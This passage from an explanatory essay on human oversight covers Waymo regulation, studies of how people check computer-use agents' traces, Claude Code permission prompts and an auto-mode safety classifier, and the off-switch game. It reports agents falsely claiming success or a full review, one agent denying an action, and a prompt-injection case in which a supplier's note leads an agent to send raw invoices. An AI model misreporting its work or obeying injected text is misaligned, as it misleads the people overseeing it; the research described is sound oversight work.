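Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin, and the Waymo was the only one of the first five vehicles to stop. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman disagrees. He roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations was perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Neither has published enough data to settle the matter.

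Crash statistics leave out the harms that matter most in these two cases. They do not count a delayed ambulance or a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone. They are also weak evidence about rare events that affect many cars at once, because 127 million ordinary miles may include very few citywide power cuts. Koopman adds that miles driven with earlier software do not guarantee the safety of a new release, and the August 2025 update is a good example.

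He also criticizes Waymo for refusing the Austin school district's request to stop operating during school bus hours. The company could have stopped only during the hours when it had a known problem and kept its lower crash rate for the rest of the day. Although an overall safety advantage is a good reason to keep driverless cars on the road, it does little to justify running them at a time and place where they keep breaking a rule that protects children.

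### Rules for remote assistance

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. An industry consortium published a voluntary best practice in 2023 that distinguishes advising a car from driving it. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's training and operations in 2025 and confirmed that they followed the best practice. Waymo also measures the accuracy of its assistants' answers, but its letter gives no figures.

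Missy Cummings, who studies automation at George Mason University, argued after the power cut that regulators should set rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA opened a public docket to revise its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, and remote assistance is one of the topics, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). That month, NHTSA also warned developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

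Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco Bay Area, introduced a bill in July that would set national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

California already regulates the training of remote assistants. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30-second response required by state law with the city's wait of more than 50 minutes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on September 30, 2026. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) explains that the law will require companies to provide local technicians, notify local governments of systemwide failures and report more about their operations. Cities will be able to penalize companies for blocking emergency crews.

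Most of these requirements take effect on July 1, 2028, two and a half years after the power cut. The law also sets rules on where "remote drivers" may work and what licenses they need. Waymo insists that its assistants are not drivers, so the law's effect on them will depend partly on how it defines "remote driver".

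## Checking an agent's account of its work: studies of Magentic-UI

A Waymo assistant answers a question while the car waits. But people who give a task to a computer-use agent often do something else until it finishes, so they have to judge work they did not watch.

A computer-use agent is a program that uses an AI model to operate a computer much as a person does. It looks at the screen or the text of a web page, chooses an action such as a click, looks at the result, and repeats this until it decides the task is done. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, works this way in a web browser and can also run code and handle files.

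Magentic-UI shows the user a trace of the agent's work, starting with a plan that the user can edit before the agent begins. Below the plan, a line of text describes each action, and a summary covers each group of actions. A second panel holds screenshots, and icons link the actions to them. The trace ends with a final answer. The user can take over the browser at any time, and the agent asks for approval before an action it cannot undo.

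In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use such a trace to find an agent's mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents.

### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file in alphabetical order, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it visited four times in a year. Although participants could edit the plan, step in or try again, they and the agent together failed in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

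In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the youth price when it could not find it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

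The one failure in the pizza task began when a participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake about a valve, but they could not see it, whereas this participant could have checked the cart in the browser.

Other participants had doubts but dropped them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

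### Three shorter displays

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. Citation explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

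Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge two wrong answers and one right one. They could also open the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The Specification display did best but took longest. Each display came with its own three questions, so easier questions may explain part of its lead. Participants ranked Specification first for overall preference. They liked the full trace least, but the eight who ranked the displays for checking put it first on average.

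### Faster, with no more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. A green check, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking an icon opened the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

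The researchers compared the displays using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. Hedges' *g* also includes a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. Dividing the 41-second difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives an effect size of 0.67, which falls to 0.65 after correction. The researchers report it as −0.65 because participants were faster with the new display.

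Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1% (an effect size of 0.18), or from 35 to 37 correct out of 48 judgments per display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers, since participants rejected two of these with the ordinary display and none with the other.

Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average rating was 3.6 with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the new one, an effect size of 0.85. When they accepted a right answer, the averages were 5.1 and 4.7. A low rating was therefore a useful warning of an error with the ordinary display, but ratings were less informative with the new one.

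These samples are too small to support many firm conclusions. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the time taken to find errors, it runs from −1.54 to 0.12, a range that includes both a very large reduction and a slight increase. The time over all answers fell by only 12 seconds, and its interval, −1.95 to 1.26, is consistent with either a decrease or an increase. The interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The interval for accuracy reaches 0.94, so a large improvement could have gone undetected.

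The way the new display was made may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers made it by hand, following the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green check beside it. The check repeated the agent's claim in a more convincing form. The researchers suspect that the rows of green checks contributed to the higher confidence.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

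Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. Participants using Flowchart, which emphasized the process most, were also the worst at catching wrong answers.

A process that looks reasonable is weak evidence that the answer is right, because a summary of the process can look the same whether or not each step worked. The outline can include "Look up the youth price" whether the agent found the price or guessed it. Suppose an agent is right on 70% of tasks, and its process looks reasonable in 90% of the successful runs and 80% of the failed ones. A reasonable-looking process then raises the probability of a right answer from 0.70 to only about 0.72, while an odd-looking one lowers it to about 0.54.

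Seeing the agent's steps is more useful for finding faults than for confirming success. One participant rejected a wrong answer because the steps didn't include a required check of whether a reviewer had a child. People also struggled without seeing the steps. Some found the Specification display hard to follow because it separated the requirements from the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often with it than with the other displays.

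### What the trace leaves out

A trace lists what the agent did, so a supervisor may be unable to tell from it what else the agent should have done. In the recipe task, for example, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible, and a list of completed steps doesn't draw attention to such an omission. One participant in the third study said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

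Users can also easily miss failed searches. An agent that cannot find a price and substitutes an estimate can still present a total that looks complete. One participant preferred Specification because it was the only display of the three that showed what the agent could not find. The third study's display therefore distinguished requirements that the evidence contradicted from those for which the agent had found no evidence.

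Assumptions and silent choices are harder still, because the user may not know there was a choice. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices. The agent could have asked, but asking about every such choice would make it tiresome to use.

The agent's assumptions about residency followed a pattern. It consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington when using the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page. On the aquarium's site, where visitors must tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed that the user lived elsewhere, which saved a click. A supervisor who knows this can check whether the agent skipped choices that needed extra effort.

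The fault-tree experiments suggest that few people will do this unprompted. But when the display listed few or no assumptions, two participants in the third study suspected that it had left some out.

### How often a report of success is false

In the cart case, the trace was wrong as well as incomplete. Published rates of such errors differ widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals.

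Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs in which a database recorded what the agents had actually changed. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 (36%) of those failures, for example by announcing a refund that did not exist. A supervisor who reads "your refund has been processed" needs to know how often such claims are false, which was about 7% of the time if every successful run also ended with a claim of success.

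False claims made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, though Advani warns that one telecom setting is not enough to establish the cause.

Malfunctioning websites make the problem much worse. For *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered copies of seven kinds of website so that, for example, a page displayed "Saved" when the server had saved nothing. Six agents attempted tasks on the altered sites. Depending on the agent, 54–85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. In one of these failed runs, the agent submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the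 order's status.

These sites were built to be difficult, so the figures are not everyday error rates. But the alterations could be overcome. They lowered the agents' success rates by an average of 23 percentage points, and lowered the success rate of people trying a sample of the tasks for the first time by 10 points.

Agents also misreport how thoroughly they have worked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 AI models to review sets of files, each set small enough for the model to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of the final reports from these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed a full review and another 27.5% did not mention the gap.

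Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that read at least part of every file. Smyth and colleagues designed demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so such claims should be less common in easier work.

In ordinary programming, the problem is less extreme but still common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of cases where users had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem, most of the claims overstated success.

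In one such case, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist, but after a restart the user saw the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each block of instructions began with a comment. A supervisor who checked only that the agent had edited the file would have found nothing wrong. Dealing with such a claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

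*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that the agent had misstated its own actions in 10.3% of them. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. OpenAI has also reported that one of its agents falsely denied something it had done.

Newer models still make false claims, though perhaps less often. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested three agent configurations that controlled robot arms. The configurations claimed success in 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. The 15% figure, for the configuration that used OpenAI's Astra model, is based on only three false claims in 20 failures.

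### Whether people notice

The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were coding errors that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did at least one further check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they did not recognize what it meant. For example, one task required a program to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but the agent's code ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

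Seeing an agent fail helped participants fix later defects, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is suggestive at most. If the effect is real, supervisors are most likely to miss a defect after an agent has followed a mistake with one correct task.

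Having another AI model check the trace may not solve the problem. Advani asked five models to distinguish false claims of success from true ones. None scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given a full description of the correct result. The models gave credit for confident language, much like the people who trusted a reasonable process.

### Evidence of the result

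Automated checkers do better when their designers limit what counts as evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft checker that judges an agent's process and outcome separately. If an agent finds the right product but a login page blocks the purchase, the checker gives full credit for the process and marks the outcome as a failure because the user has no product.

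The checker also looks for unrequested side effects, such as extra items in a cart, and gives screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. It wrongly accepted 1–8% of failed runs, while two earlier checkers wrongly accepted at least 22% and 45%.

A screenshot can still mislead if a page displays a change that the server never saved. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore built *VeriCUA*, a checker that can inspect files, databases and settings after the agent has finished. It treats the agent's completion message as "asserted" evidence, which can guide the inspection but cannot establish that a requirement has been met. The checker needs "attested" evidence, such as the contents of the saved file, to establish that.

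The checker marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. It rejected about 80% of false completion reports, and it accepted failed runs at most half as often as an AI model that only reviewed the agent's recorded screens. It also left 18–30% of runs undecided, which is a reasonable tradeoff if a person can review them.

This approach works best for tasks that change something. Answering a question about aquarium passes creates no file or order to inspect. The supervisor has to compare the answer with a source, such as the aquarium's price page, and must still decide which assumptions apply.

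### Five invoices

Yin and colleagues explain their scoring with the task "mark all five unread invoice emails as read," which is easy to check by hand. An agent passes only if it marks all five as read and leaves every other message unchanged.

Suppose a supervisor has 12 unread emails, five of them invoices. Before starting the agent, she writes down what the inbox should look like afterward. The agent then reports that it has marked five invoices as read, and its trace shows five clicks, each with a confirmation.

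Without opening the trace, she reloads the inbox in her own browser, because the agent's page might show changes that the server never saved. No new mail has arrived. Seven messages are unread, as she predicted, but the count would be the same if the agent had marked the wrong five messages. So she searches for unread invoices and finds one.

| Messages | Unread before | Should be unread now | Unread now |
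|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| All others | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 7 |

The agent must have marked one other message by mistake. She checks the messages that should still be unread and finds a newsletter, "How to send a better invoice", marked as read. The agent had made every click in the trace and its confirmations were accurate, but one of them was for the newsletter. She marks the newsletter as unread and opens the fifth invoice, which is due that afternoon.

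## Approving an agent's next command: permission prompts in Claude Code

The supervisor with the unread invoices could check her inbox after the agent finished and undo its mistake. But a programmer whose agent deletes the wrong folder may have no copy to restore, so many coding agents ask before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. The programmer sees the proposed action in a permission prompt and allows or refuses it.

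### What the prompt leaves out

Most commercial agents prompt the user with a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). What the command does may depend on files that the prompt does not show. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues give the example of "make clean && make", which removes the leftovers of the last build and builds the program again. A file in the project, the Makefile, defines what counts as leftovers. The same prompt can therefore appear in one project where the command deletes a folder that the next build will recreate, and in another where it deletes the source code and its entire history.

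The destination of data can be just as unclear, because the command may give it only as a nickname. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that the same upload of code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether it goes to a team's private store or a public one.

Sometimes whether a command is harmful depends on the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains the raw invoices.

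*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. Among the reports that made clear whether users could recover from the harm, 40% involved some permanent loss. That share is probably lower for everyday errors, because people are more likely to report disasters than near misses.

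### How often people refuse

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 article. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. If only two commands in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 98. But Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users have at some point turned them off or set Claude Code to stop prompting them about a shell command.

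Programmers describe themselves as fairly attentive. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so one would expect them to notice a plainly dangerous command.

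### The swapped prompt

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

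The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The remaining figures below were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as dangerous.

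Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how late the dangerous command appeared, so the later group may have included a larger share of people who clicked through prompts quickly. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

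### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in an announcement that auto mode would become the default. It has not published the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so the high score probably does not come from blocking nearly everything.

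The testers also had no code of their own at stake. Someone who believes a test environment contains nothing valuable can reasonably approve almost anything, but might read more carefully on a laptop that holds a year's work. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. But even if they caught three times as many there, they would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

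One clear danger is also unlike the usual dangerous command, which is related to the task but goes further than the user intended. Anthropic tested the earlier classifier on 52 real actions of this kind, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not asked it to overwrite the shared history. Users have the advantage of knowing what they meant, but Anthropic has no comparable figure for how often they miss such actions.

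Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

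Those percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of which involved serious harm, so the modes were equally safe. If the safety systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all 12 that involved serious harm in each mode, the rates would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if attempts that the classifier blocked also caused sessions to be flagged. Flagging could also bias the comparison against auto mode, and Anthropic has not published the counts needed to check.

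Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so serious harm may have been possible more often in manual sessions. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence for auto mode.

### Why plans may draw more scrutiny

Anthropic's figures show that users reject plans 13 times as often as single commands, but not why. One plausible reason is that plans are easier to judge. A plan is usually written in ordinary language, so a programmer can compare it with the goal without working out what a line of code will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks plans among the most informative things that agents ask people to approve.

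Timing may matter too. Changing course at the planning stage wastes little work because the agent usually hasn't done much yet, whereas refusing a command in the middle of a task holds up everything after it.

The two rejection rates may also measure different things. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but they have less reason to refuse a command that looks fine. The 39% rejection rate for plans therefore does not show that people catch dangerous ones.

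### Putting the consequences in the prompt

If plans get more attention partly because they are more informative, better prompts should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, divided equally among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests involving email, documents or purchases.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
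|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer still had to compare this with the user's instructions. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The experiment therefore supports adding information more strongly than it supports organizing it this way. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of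 30 unsafe requests with either version.

Even with the shortest prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. This is probably partly because the tasks differed, and partly because half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe and each person made only 12 scored decisions. People in the vehicle experiments also seemed to check advice more closely when the agent was often wrong.

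Reading 100 detailed prompts at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so a company that wants people to read detailed prompts will probably have to show them fewer prompts.

### Letting a classifier choose the questions

Auto mode screens actions before they reach the user. It allows some without review, including reading files and editing those inside the project, where programmers can usually undo changes. A classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands and actions that reach the network. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reasons about those. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

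The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It also does not receive the results of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions. These limits make it more independent of the agent than a person who reads the agent's reasons, but it may lack the information to show where a file name or job number came from.

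Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. With the error rates from Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier would block about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. A person who reviewed the 48 blocked actions would find about one in six dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 under manual approval. The other two dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing them. A person who reviewed all 10,000 actions would stop only one or two of the ten dangerous ones if they did as well as Anthropic's testers.

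It is less clear that people answer more carefully when they see fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of these seven. For another group, an automated check approved eight actions and left ten for people to review, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group was no stricter, approving 46% of the seven.

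Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, including 24 of 56 they had earlier said the assistant should never take. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewers who tire and found that asking about every action could let more dangerous ones through than asking selectively. No experiment with people has yet confirmed this for agents.

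In auto mode, the classifier determines what users see, and they cannot easily check the results. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often forced users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review with little transparency or control.

A classifier that reads only text has the same blind spot as a person. Wu and colleagues tested six existing systems on commands that ran a tool with hidden harmful code. One was auto mode, with another company's model as its classifier. Every system let harm through in at least 35% of the dangerous tasks. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment and gives an AI reviewer a list of what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the same dangerous tasks, and only 1% of matching safe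 tasks were blocked. Caper can't take back data that has left the computer, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run.

Anthropic has since given its classifier some of the facts that a command leaves out. Before an action that could discard unsaved code changes, the classifier now gets information about which changes are at risk. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public. These facts would also help a person in manual mode.

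### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." A good supervisor needs to know the work, stay alert and understand what the agent is doing. When agents do most of the work, people get less practice at it and lose touch with the details. They then judge the agent's work by easier signs, such as how fluent an explanation sounds. The paper extends psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare cases in which they most need to step in.

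The evidence they cite comes mostly from other activities. A study of colonoscopy suggested that doctors lost skill after working with AI, and a study of essay writing found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because those doctors, like supervisors, have to spot abnormalities, but it was observational and cannot rule out other causes. Brain connectivity is a very indirect measure of judgment. Neither study shows that months of approving an agent's actions make people worse at it.

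The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment doesn't show a lasting decline either, because it happened within a session and a break might have reversed it. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had grown less careful over time, which fits the argument better, but some of them may have done so because they learned that their agent rarely makes serious mistakes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn of a possible feedback loop. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves a confident, simplified plan teaches the agent to produce more plans like it. Those plans are easier to skim, so the next user may examine them even less.

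They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, they point out, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize. They accept that better tools would help but doubt that tools alone can solve the problem, because a person still needs skill and attention to use an explanation.

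If they are right, auto mode could make the problem worse by giving people even less practice. But clicking through prompts without reading them is poor practice, so users may not lose much when the prompts disappear. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend doing some of the work without the agent and writing down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, either of which would be more useful practice.

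They also suggest planting errors to see whether supervisors notice, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Anthropic's swapped prompt was a test of this kind, and an employer could repeat it with its own staff. Someone who catches 90% of dangerous commands would miss three planted ones in a row only 0.1% of the time, while someone who catches 13.6% would miss all three about 65% of the time. Three misses in a row would be a good reason to give the person a break or more training.

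Such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge, and a manager could misuse the results in performance reviews. The tests might still improve attention directly, because people who know that some prompts are traps have more reason to read each one.

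## When an agent should defer to a less informed human: the off-switch game

The users of a coding agent choose how often it must ask them before it acts. Game theorists have studied the same choice from the agent's side, working out when an agent that is trying to achieve what a person wants should ask that person before acting. Their models contain only a few possible situations with known payoffs, so a reader can check every step by hand.

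### A robot that can bypass its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Doing nothing has a value of 0. Only the human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot's only aim is to get her the best result.

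Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because a rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, which is the expected harm the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting or shutting down, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

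The result weakens if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 40%. A robot that is 90% sure the action is good should wait only if she errs less than 10% of the time. So when a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should wait only if she is wrong less often than it would be by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

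Two later papers also drop the assumption of a perfectly rational human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot cannot always trust her to leave it on when the action is good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, under several models of imperfect judgment, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

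Her answer must also depend on whether the action is good. If she approves everything, waiting is worth the same as acting at once. Anthropic's testers came close to this, approving most of the dangerous commands.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence in its own estimates proposes worse actions, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it.

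### Deleting files with half the facts each

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the agent each see only part of the situation, but they still want the same result, and the human is still rational.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

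| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 (files deleted) | −5 (computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (files remain) | +5 (files deleted faster) |

If the agent always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

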